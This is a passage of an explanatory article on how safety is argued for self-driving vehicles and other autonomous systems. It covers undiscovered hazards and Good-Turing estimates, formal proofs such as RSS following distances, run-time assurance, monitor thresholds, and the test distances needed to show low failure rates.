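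Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million tickets, which will probably include no jackpot, although the jackpot is the most important outcome. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile. A surprise can also come from objects that are common in the training data, such as a person, a pole and a sign. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and later drive on, but if a road worker is holding the sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the worker turns it round.

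Because of the heavy tail, judging hazards one at a time can also understate the total risk. Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry tends to check that no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risks. In the earlier example of a fleet with 10,000 kinds of hazard, each kind arose only once in 10 million km. Each could meet a limit of one occurrence per 5 million km, and the fleet would still encounter a dangerous situation every 1,000 km. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks for the whole vehicle, but the total will leave out any hazard that the analysis missed.

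The argument shows what would follow if the tail were heavy, but developers have to find out how heavy it is for their own system. A shuttle on one fenced route probably has a much lighter tail than a robotaxi in a city. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, agrees that rare scenarios together dominate the safety risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says that finding enough of the unknown hazards might be too expensive, even if all the evidence about known ones looks good. Koopman thinks that robotaxis will, for a long time, need remote staff to handle novel situations, though this works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help.

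### Estimating how much is still undiscovered

Developers can estimate the weight of the tail from their own records. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and it is known as Good-Turing estimation. Suppose engineers have recorded 200 triggering events, meaning occasions on which some circumstance exposed a weakness in the system. They sort the events into kinds, such as "low sun behind a cyclist", and find that 30 of the events were the only one of their kind. The estimate is:

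```
chance that the next event is of a new kind
    = events of a kind seen only once / all events
    = 30 / 200
    = 15%
```

This works because each recorded event can be tested as if it were the next one. If each event is removed in turn, the other 199 include none of its kind in 30 of the 200 cases, or 15%. The chance that the next event is of a kind not yet recorded should therefore be about 15%.

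The general formula gives the same result. In the version that *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* gives for linguistics, a kind seen r times receives an adjusted count of (r + 1) × N(r+1) / N(r), where N(r) is the number of kinds seen exactly r times. For a kind never seen, r is zero and the adjusted count is N(1) / N(0). N(0), the number of undiscovered kinds, is unknown, but it cancels out when the adjusted count is multiplied by N(0) to cover all of them. This leaves N(1), which is 30, and dividing by the 200 events gives 30 / 200.

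The method would also distinguish the two imaginary fleets, which have the same overall rate of dangerous situations. After 200 events, the fleet with ten kinds of hazard would have seen each kind about 20 times, and the estimate would be close to zero. In the fleet with 10,000 kinds, about 196 of the 200 events would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 98%.

The 15% is a share of triggering events, not of kilometres. If a triggering event occurs every 1,000 km and engineers perfectly fix every kind they have seen, a new kind will still turn up about every 6,700 km. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the new events could all be harmless or could include the worst ones.

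Several assumptions lie behind the figure:

- **The kinds are sensible.** If engineers describe every event in enough detail, all 200 become unique and the estimate is 100%. If they file everything under "something was in the way", it is zero. They should therefore fix the categories before they count.
- **The record includes the events that matter.** If the vehicle misses a pedestrian and nobody notices, the event never enters the count.
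- **The events are independent.** One foggy morning can produce 20 similar events, which makes a rare condition look familiar and the estimate too low. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) names dependencies between triggering conditions as a challenge that remains open.
- **The future resembles the past.** The next event has to come from the same mix of conditions as the record.

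The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the engineers collected all 200 events in summer, and in winter a fifth of triggering events involve snow. All of those will be new, as will 15% of the rest, so the chance that a triggering event is of a new kind rises from 15% to 32% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15). The engineers could not predict this increase from the summer record. A new type of scooter or a move to another city could have the same effect. So could a software update, since it changes which circumstances cause trouble.

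Even in a stable environment, seeing a kind of event once doesn't mean the system can handle it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to deployed machine learning by also counting conditions that have some examples but too few to rely on. For the 200 events, the figure would then be above 15%.

### What an argument may claim from a finished analysis

A finished hazard analysis can support a claim about each hazard it lists. Gleirscher and Carlan base this claim on evidence that analysts identified the cause correctly, that a design change addresses it, and that engineers implemented and verified the change. In the train example, the design change is more robust door sensors, and the verification is a test showing that they work.

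A claim about the whole hazard list needs different support. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory that require the developer to justify the choice of method, the criteria for judging risk and the competence of the analysts. The templates also include a claim that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios. Nobody can prove this claim for an open street, and the comparison by Sulaman and colleagues suggests that a single method would support it only weakly, even for a simple braking system. Two methods, applied by people who don't see each other's results, give better support, and the overlap between their lists indicates how much both may have missed.

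The campus shuttle's operator could defensibly claim that two teams analysed the route with different methods, that every hazard either team found has a tested countermeasure, and that about 15% of triggering events are still expected to be of a new kind. The operator would need separate evidence that the shuttle responds safely to something it has never encountered, for example by stopping when it can't identify an object. The operator would also have to recalculate the 15% when the first snow falls or the university opens a second entrance.

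## Formal proof and run-time safeguards: what they guarantee and what they assume

A shuttle on an open street will eventually meet a situation that no one has listed as a hazard. Formal proof and run-time assurance offer some protection because neither works through such a list. Formal proof shows mathematically that a property holds in every case a model allows. Run-time assurance adds a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the main one is about to do something dangerous. Both depend on a description of the world, and engineers need other evidence to show that the description is right.

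### What a proof establishes

A correct formal proof shows that a property holds in a model of the system whenever a set of assumptions holds. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, uses the example of traffic lights modelled in TLA+, a language for describing how a design behaves over time. The model of a junction contains every sequence of states that its lights can pass through, and a typical property is that no more than one light is ever green.

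A proof covers every sequence of events in the model, including ones nobody thought of, whereas tests cover only the sequences somebody tried. But if the model leaves out power cuts, the proof doesn't show what the lights will do when the power comes back.

### A provably safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that come with proofs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye as a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. For two cars in one lane, the smallest safe gap is:

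```
d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead)
```

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the two cars (zero if the formula gives a negative number) | to be calculated |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the car ahead | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Strongest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
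| b_own | Weakest braking of the rear car after that | 4 m/s² |
| b_lead | Strongest braking of the car ahead | 8 m/s² |

The formula describes a bad case. The car ahead brakes as hard as the rules assume it can, while the rear car speeds up for half a second and then brakes only moderately:

```
Rear car while responding   20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5²  =  10.25 m
Rear car braking            21² / (2 × 4)            =  55.1 m
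Car ahead braking           20² / (2 × 8)            =  25.0 m

Safe gap                    10.25 + 55.1 − 25.0      =  about 40 m
```

To prove that this gap is enough, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first find the moment when the cars are closest. The rear car brakes more gently, so once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The proof therefore only has to compare where they stop.

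The rest of the proof is an induction over time. While the gap is larger than d, the rear car may drive in any way. When the gap falls to d, the car must brake once its response time is over, and by the first step this prevents a collision. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the car stops and may not move until the gap is safe. In both cases the argument restarts from a safe gap, so it holds for a drive of any length. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

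Now suppose it rains, and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s². Its braking distance grows to 73.5 metres and the safe gap to about 59. If the car still keeps a gap of 40 metres and the bad case occurs, it will hit the stopped car ahead at about 38 km/h. The proof is still valid, but it covers only cars that brake at least as hard as the value in the formula, and this one no longer does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet or icy roads, so a person or a sensor has to establish how slippery the road is.

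### What the proof leaves to other evidence

Braking isn't the only input that can be wrong. The table changes one value of the dry-road example at a time.

| What is different | Gap needed | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 m | |
| Own car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 58.8 m | Brake and tyre tests on wet roads |
| Car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m | Measurements of other vehicles |
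| Car ahead is moving at 15 m/s instead of 20 | 51.3 m | Tests of perception |
| Response takes 1 s instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m | Timing of the computer and brakes |

Perception errors can be worse than the fourth row suggests, since a car that doesn't detect the vehicle ahead calculates no gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave sensing to separate validation on recorded data, with at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. How much data this validation needs is a question for statistical testing.

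The proof depends on other drivers' behaviour through b_lead, the hardest braking it assumes from the car ahead. If that car brakes harder, the induction fails, and the rear car can't know how good the other car's brakes are. Assuming unlimited braking would be cautious, but the formula would then treat every car ahead as already standing still. In the example, that means a gap of 65 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values. That seems right, because the choice determines how much risk from hard braking everybody behind has to accept, which a theorem can't settle.

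The choice of property also matters. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, which is weaker than ensuring it is never in one. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that avoiding all such situations would mean staying in the car park. Passengers can still be hurt in these crashes and may want to know how often they happen.

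Some properties can't be expressed in the chosen specification language, which is Wayne's main point about TLA+. A TLA+ formula describes a single sequence of states, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". It can't express "the shuttle fails to detect at most one pedestrian in a million", because that is a claim about frequency across many sequences. Other tools can calculate with probabilities, but someone has to measure those probabilities first.

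Finally, RSS assumes that the hardware works and the software has no errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave faults in either to ISO 26262. If the brakes fail completely, b_own is zero and no gap is large enough.

The same division of labour appears in robots other than road vehicles. Farrell and colleagues describe the Care-O-bot, a robot butler in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Researchers verified the robot's decisions using model checking, which searches all the states of a model. The robot relies on sensors in the house to tell where people are, so a faulty sensor could cause it to take the wrong action even when it follows a verified rule. In another of their cases, a robot hands a table leg to a person, whose gaze, hand position and grip should all be right before the handover. For this robot, the researchers combined formal verification with simulation-based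 tests.

### A simple controller in reserve

In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the system, and a backup controller takes over or corrects the command when the monitor detects that a limit is approaching. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller in this case was a person, but it could also be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

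The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from a smaller group, the safe set, from which the controller can keep the system within the rules indefinitely. When the campus shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h and is 5 metres from a person, it breaks no rule but is outside the safe set, because it needs almost 8 metres to stop.

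If the backup controller can always hold the system inside the safe set, the guarantee applies whatever the main controller does. Developers can then change the main software without verifying it all over again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that this is meant to add confidence, and that some confidence in the main controller is still needed.

Engineers can build the backup in several ways. In the Simplex architecture, control switches completely from a complex controller to a simple one. A filter can instead alter each command only as much as safety requires. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a second controller, with control laws from the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within limits the simpler design could handle. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues,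 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural-network controllers provably prevent collisions within groups of F-16s, even though they sometimes issue unsafe commands.

Aviation has a standard for this method, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which was written with drones in mind. The standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that developers can't certify in the traditional way. A drone maker could, for example, use car components with a long service history but without the paperwork that aviation requires.

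*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains how the architecture works, based on the draft of that edition. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency. A safety monitor checks for misbehaviour and signals a switch to hand control to a recovery function, such as a climb away from the ground, when needed. Developers do not have to prove the complex function trustworthy, but all these simpler parts need the assurance level that it would have needed.

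The draft's most useful idea is coverage. Developers describe where the complex function is meant to operate, for example by speed or sensor range. At every point, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must develop one or prevent the function from operating there. For example, if a drone's only recovery function is to climb, it can't recover under a bridge, so its maker must add another recovery function or keep the drone away from bridges.

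With several monitors, the recovery functions can conflict. One monitor may trigger a climb to avoid terrain while another triggers a descent to avoid traffic. Nagarajan and colleagues mention a proposal, from work that grew out of a NASA project, to settle such conflicts based on risk. RSS avoids the problem more neatly, at least for following distances, because each nearby car sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the strictest limit satisfies all the others. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

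These safeguards still depend on a model. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. A safe set calculated for dry tarmac is too large on ice, where the shuttle needs 13 metres to stop, so the backup would brake too late. One remedy is to calculate with a range of possible behaviour, but this makes the system more cautious in good conditions too. An RSS car that assumes its own braking could be anywhere between 3 and 4 m/s² has to keep a distance of 59 metres on dry roads too.

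### Monitors that must recognise the unfamiliar

Engineers can calculate a limit for height above the ground, but it is harder to say when a camera image is too unlike the training data, or when rain is heavy enough to put the shuttle outside its operating domain. Monitors for these conditions typically produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the shuttle stops. A more sensitive threshold catches more real exits from the domain but also gives more false alarms.

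This trade-off is harder when the events are rare. Suppose the shuttle runs such a check once a minute and is outside its operating domain in one check out of 1,000. Over 100,000 checks, or about 139 days of 12 hours, two thresholds with invented rates might perform as follows.

| | Sensitive threshold | Tolerant threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real exits detected | 95% | 80% |
| False alarms among normal checks | 1% | 0.1% |
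| Real exits missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 999, about 7 a day | 100, fewer than 1 a day |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 44% |

Even if a monitor detects 95% of exits and is right in 99% of normal checks, more than nine out of ten of its alarms would be false. Seven needless stops a day would annoy passengers and could block other people, so the operator would be under pressure to choose the tolerant threshold, which misses four times as many exits. A safety argument should therefore give both error rates at the threshold in use, and how often real exits occur.

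The rates hold only for conditions covered by the trials, and the shuttle's trials did not include ice. Ice can be invisible to a camera, so a thermometer or wheel-slip sensor would be a better monitor.

The monitor's performance matters most when the component it guards has failed. If both were trained on the same data, they may fail on the same pedestrians, just as two detectors can. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to estimate the correlation between such failures from experimental data where possible. For the shuttle, that means testing the monitor on images in which the detector actually missed a pedestrian, as well as on a general set of unusual images.

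### Formal models of the environment

If guarantees are only as good as the model behind them, one response is to build better models of the world. Farrell and colleagues describe research on models of traffic in space and time that let software detect conflicts and plan manoeuvres by logical reasoning. The pipe-following underwater vehicle uses online reachability, which calculates during the mission which states the vehicle could reach, given the uncertainty about its surroundings. Engineers can use such models to analyse situations that no vehicle has been in.

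A structural causal model is a more ambitious kind. It lists the relevant variables and gives each one an equation that derives it from its direct causes. Take the shuttle in sleet, with invented numbers:

```
detection distance  =  12 m, or 9 m in sleet
braking             =  3 m/s², or 2 m/s² in sleet
stopping distance   =  0.5 s × speed + speed² / (2 × braking)

collision possible if stopping distance > detection distance
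```

At 20 km/h, the weaker braking lengthens the stopping distance to about 10.5 metres, still less than the 12 metres at which the camera normally detects a person. The shorter detection distance of 9 metres would also be enough with normal braking. Engineers who tested the brakes and the camera separately could therefore pass both. But sleet affects both at once, and then the shuttle can't stop in time. The model captures this combined effect because sleet appears in two of its equations.

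The causal model also shows what an intervention would do. Reducing the speed to 15 km/h cuts the stopping distance in sleet to about 6.4 metres. Records of past trips might not reveal this. If human drivers had always driven very slowly in sleet, the records would show few near misses on those days, and a purely statistical model might make sleet look harmless. A causal model separates the effect of the weather from the effect of the drivers' caution.

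The objection is that somebody has to validate the equations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the software almost perfectly, but the next version very rarely behaves strangely, in a way that confuses human drivers and leads to accidents. The simulator will miss those accidents if nobody modelled how people react to that behaviour.

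This argument applies only in part to causal models, which are designed to predict the effects of changes. The equation for braking will still hold after a software update because it comes from physics, but a model of how cyclists respond to a hesitating shuttle depends on observation, and no one has observed their response to behaviour that no shuttle has shown before. Farrell and colleagues also list the unpredictable physical environment among the main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems.

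Developers can still test a formal model against a simulation or measurements from the real vehicle. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model, uses them to measure how well the model agrees with a driving simulation, and uses any counterexamples from the simulation to refine the formal model. This can expose errors in either the model or the simulation, but if the two agree, they may still share a mistake about real roads. The shuttle could check its braking equation in service by comparing each stop with the prediction. Gentle stops would provide little evidence, because a stop at 1 m/s² doesn't show whether the shuttle could have braked at 3 m/s².

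### Cheaper proofs about code

Proofs about software used to take experts years. Language models have changed that, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic, an AI company, and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) that the work took a few weeks.

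The proofs began from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the program would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, and a proof checker confirmed them. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way. The results hold for single-threaded programs on a modeled machine with a particular type of processor, Linux and a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

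This matters for autonomous systems because learned components depend on much ordinary software. Bloomfield and colleagues warned in 2020 that errors in the libraries and tools around a learned component could affect its accuracy. If the shuttle's image-decoding library is proven not to crash, its engineers can remove one cause of detection failure from their fault analysis, provided the shuttle's computer matches the model used in the proof.

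"Does not crash" is an unusually convenient property, though, because it means the same for every program and people can state it without knowing what the program is for. "Stop for anyone on the crossing" has no fixed meaning, as the example of the students chatting at the kerb shows. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they support it with examples. In one benchmark, language models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions were almost always grammatical but scored only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When the benchmark's team asked Claude to describe one piece of software, it essentially reproduced the textbook algorithm from a research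 paper.

A valid proof can also establish nothing useful. Tolmach and Klaus describe a tool that received a false calculation starting from 3^x = 5. The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the theorem applied to no cases and the false calculation became provable. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) therefore proposes separate checks on whether the proof checker accepts a proof, whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. A condition defined as always true would pass the first two checks. The equivalent for the shuttle would be a proof that it never hits anyone, assuming that nobody steps out less than 12 metres ahead. A computer could check that proof in seconds, but somebody would have to watch the crossing to find out whether the assumption is true.

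## Testing and simulation: how much evidence a low failure rate needs

An observer at the crossing can count how often people step out too close to the shuttle, and a developer can count a test fleet's collisions. The rarer the event has to be, the longer the counting takes. For the failure rates people expect of a vehicle, it usually takes longer than a developer can wait. Engineers can shorten the test in several ways, each of which replaces some of the driving with an assumption.

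### Three divided by the distance

Suppose a fleet has an unknown collision rate of r per kilometre, and its collisions are independent of each other. The chance of driving n kilometres without a collision is then e^(−r·n). Engineers look for the rate at which such a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

```
e^(−r·n)  =  0.05
r·n       =  −ln 0.05  =  3.0
r         =  3 / n
```

At any higher rate, a collision-free run would be even less likely. After n kilometres without a collision, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. This is where the three comes from in the rule of thumb that testing must last three to ten times the acceptable interval between failures.

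If the limit is one collision per 3.85 million km, the fleet has to drive about 11.5 million km without a collision. The campus shuttle covers at most 240 km in a 12-hour day, so a single shuttle would need about 130 years. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for deaths on US roads, using a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got about 275 million miles. That would take 100 cars more than 12 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour.

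A collision during the test does not end it, but makes it longer:

| Collisions during the test | Distance needed to support one per 3.85 million km |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 million km |
| 1 | 18.3 million km |
| 2 | 24.2 million km |
| 5 | 40.5 million km |

Vehicles that are safer than required often fail the shortest test, which is to drive 11.5 million km without a collision. A fleet with half the permitted collision rate has a 78% chance of failing, and even a fleet with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 26% chance.

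Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even longer. If the car's death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles to show it. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), about 43 people would die over that distance. With human drivers, about 54 would die. Over a much shorter distance, a 20% difference could easily be due to chance.

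Aviation faced this problem before driverless cars did. It commonly uses a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing can't establish such rates for life-critical software in any practical time. They argued that having several teams write the same program independently doesn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to show that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. If engineers know only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has about a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours.

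### What an update does to the count

Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero, as a repair does. A fleet of 100 robotaxis that each drive 400 km a day needs about 290 days to cover 11.5 million km. A developer that updates the software every six weeks would need nearly 700 such cars to finish the test between updates.

Developers can avoid collecting some of the evidence again by recording what the sensors received. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the release and approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. BMW's engineers keep the raw sensor data from each experiment and run every new software version on them, so they don't have to repeat the experiments.

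This works well for perception, because a recording of a pedestrian is a valid test for any version of the software. It works less well for driving decisions, because if the new version brakes earlier than the old one, a recorded cyclist will still react to the old braking. Werling and colleagues also recommend restricting developers' access to validation data, so that they can't tune the software to pass on that particular data.

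### Counting what engineers knew before the test

Engineers usually have evidence about a system before they test it, because they have analysed the design, tested its parts and perhaps run an earlier model for years. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with the test results, but a developer who starts out confident enough can reach almost any conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this freedom by having the engineers commit to one statement they can defend, then using the least favourable set of prior beliefs consistent with it.

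Suppose they are 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. For a test without deaths, the least favourable beliefs put this 90% at exactly a hundredth and the other 10% just above the human rate. The driving then has to distinguish between these two possibilities:

```
Odds that the car is safe, before the test   90 : 10  =   9
Odds needed for 95% confidence               95 : 5   =  19
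Factor that the driving must supply          19 / 9   =  2.1
```

Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because a clean mile is a little more likely with the safer car. The odds reach 19 after about 69 million miles, the figure that *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* compares with RAND's 275 million. The same calculation gives very different distances for other starting points:

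| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

In the last row, the prior evidence alone has proved the claim. In the first, the conservative method demands more driving than RAND's.

The saving also disappears if one person dies during the 69 million miles. Confidence then falls from 95% to about 16% at best, because one death is a hundred times less likely with the safer car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* argues that this severity serves public safety, since other Bayesian methods can contain unintended optimistic assumptions. It also finds that every method it compares requires a prohibitive distance once the test includes as many deaths as RAND's figures imply.

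Much therefore depends on how the engineers arrive at the 90%. Dong and colleagues propose deriving prior evidence about a learned component from its robustness and its operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Testing by operational profile is established practice for conventional software, but they found only two recent works that explicitly used it for learned components. If the engineers base their confidence on a hazard analysis instead, it will be too high whenever the analysis has missed a serious hazard.

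### Learning from near misses

Close calls are much more common than collisions. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate a thousand-year flood from a few decades of river levels, offers a way to extrapolate from one to the other. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which measurements pass a high threshold follow one family of curves. Each curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ:

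```
chance of passing the threshold by more than x  =  (1 + ξ·x/σ)^(−1/ξ)
```

Suppose the shuttle measures how much room remains each time it stops for a person. In 10,000 stops, 100 leave less than 2 metres, and these fall short by 25 cm on average. A collision is a shortfall of 2 metres or more, and none has happened yet. The table shows three curves with the same average shortfall.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a close stop ends in a collision | Expected collisions |
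|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0, since no shortfall can exceed 1.5 m | none |
| 0 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300,000 stops |
| 0.2 | 1 in 243 | 1 in 24,000 stops |

Direct testing would need 900,000 stops without a collision to support the middle figure, far more than the 10,000 stops used here. But with only 100 close stops, the 95% range for ξ extends about 0.2 to either side of the estimate. If the best estimate is zero, the data are compatible with all three rows.

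The method also assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a close stop. This is plausible if the shuttle sometimes brakes a little late. But if it fails to detect somebody at all, it doesn't brake, and this can happen without any earlier series of ever-closer stops to warn of a collision. In BMW's method, Werling and colleagues describe ordinary errors, such as somewhat late detection, with continuous curves, but they estimate the chance of a complete failure by counting, which still requires a large number of trials.

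### Simulating the dangerous encounters

A simulation can leave out the uneventful driving. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in one of every 1,000 encounters at the crossing, and one in 1,000 of these ends in a collision. The overall risk is then one collision per million encounters. To estimate it to within about 20%, a developer needs around 100 simulated collisions, which would take 100 million encounters. If the developer simulates only encounters in which a child runs out, 100,000 are enough, and dividing the resulting collision rate by 1,000 gives the overall risk.

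The division relies on an assumption about how often children run out. If they run out in one encounter in 300, the real risk is more than three times the estimate, and no number of simulated encounters will reveal this. The developer also has to know that collisions don't come from a kind of encounter that nobody simulated.

BMW's method works in this way, one hazardous scenario at a time. In an illustrative example with simplified numbers, Werling and colleagues consider a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, which happens once in 50 hours of driving. They draw 100,000 versions of the scenario, with different speeds, angles and sensor errors, and find a 5.6 in 100,000 chance of a severe or fatal injury:

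```
0.02 scenarios per hour × 0.000056  =  about 1.1 injuries per million hours
```

The human drivers in the example cause only 0.15 such injuries per million hours, so the engineers have to improve the design. The simulation result has a margin of about 20% either way, which accounts for random sampling error but not for mistakes in the sensor data, the accident statistics or the simulated physics.

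Developers must also choose which conditions to vary, and Werling and colleagues show how a reasonable plan can miss one that matters. They generated results from a known formula for the distance at which a sensor detects the blocking vehicle. They first changed one condition at a time over 100 experiments and found no effect from the vehicle's angle. They then tried all 16 combinations of four conditions in 96 experiments and found a clear effect. The first set of experiments missed it because they varied the angle only at low speed, where it makes no difference in the formula. At high speed, it makes a large difference.

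Some simulation tools search for failures instead of sampling encounters at their natural frequency. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a search that produces many collisions, a large share of which are nearly identical. The tool therefore groups crashes in which the vehicles' positions and speeds match closely over the last eight recorded steps before the crash. Such a search helps developers find bugs, but the number of crashes it finds depends on how extensively the tool searched. Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which aims to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures occur in use.

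### Comparing the simulation with the machine

A simulated result is evidence about the real machine only if the two behave alike, which also has to be tested. In BMW's method, engineers rerun a selection of the simulated cases with the actual vehicle and compare the results. The 3/n bound applies to this comparison too. If 300 random cases all match, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 1% of cases, at 95% confidence. This is weak support for a claim about one encounter in a million, because the 1% could include every encounter in which the real vehicle would crash. Engineers can make better use of the 300 runs by choosing cases in which the simulated vehicle narrowly avoided a collision.

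Some differences appear only on real hardware, as they did with the robot arm for grasping space debris. Simulating cameras and other sensors is difficult because the artificial data must cause the same software errors as real rain or glare.

BMW's method largely avoids this difficulty by not simulating the images. The simulator provides the position of every object, and the engineers add errors of the size and frequency they measured with real sensors. For scenarios that are rare on the road, they collect these measurements on a test track. The simulated sensors are only as realistic as these measurements, so an effect that never occurred on the track, such as a reflection from a wet tanker, will also be missing from the simulation.

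### Three channels and a vote

Redundancy could reduce the amount of test data needed the most. In another of BMW's examples, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the camera misses none, the radar misses one and the lidar misses two. As a precaution, Werling and colleagues add one failure and one success to each sensor's count, so the camera's estimated miss rate is 1 in 1,002 instead of zero. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

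The result depends heavily on the word "independently". Suppose each of the three channels fails once in 1,000 demands:

```
Independent failures
  3 pairs × 0.001 × 0.001                     =   3 in a million

Common causes make up 1% of each channel's failures
  0.01 × 0.001                                =  10 in a million
  plus the remaining independent failures     =   3 in a million
  total                                       =  13 in a million
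```

A common cause here is anything that disables all three channels at once, such as an object that no sensor can tell apart from its background. Even a 1% share makes the failure rate more than four times as high. The next table lists other shares and the number of encounters without a joint failure that engineers would need to rule out each one with 95% confidence.

| Share of common causes | System failures per million demands | Encounters needed to rule it out |
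|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | |
| 0.1% | 4 | 3 million |
| 1% | 13 | 300,000 |
| 10% | 102 | 30,000 |

The 1,000 encounters used to measure the individual sensors are therefore far too few to show that common causes of failure are unimportant. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiple versions of a program applies here too, because most of the testing avoided on the whole system is needed instead to show that the sensors fail independently.

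The type of dependence matters as well as its strength. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses the beta-binomial model, which suits cases where some pedestrians are harder for every sensor to detect. With the same correlation between any two channels as in the 1% example, this model gives about 33 system failures per million demands instead of 13. A common cause disables all three channels at once, whereas hard-to-see pedestrians more often cause only two to fail, which is enough to outvote the third.

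Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar can both struggle to distinguish stationary objects from the background, and acknowledge that the degree of dependence is hard to estimate because failures are rare. BMW's method therefore uses different sensor types, trains their software on separate data and measures performance in each scenario, so that stationary objects get their own failure rates. These measures give engineers good reasons to expect few common causes of failure, but the value for dependence in the calculation still comes partly from expert judgement.

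### When the test data are wrong

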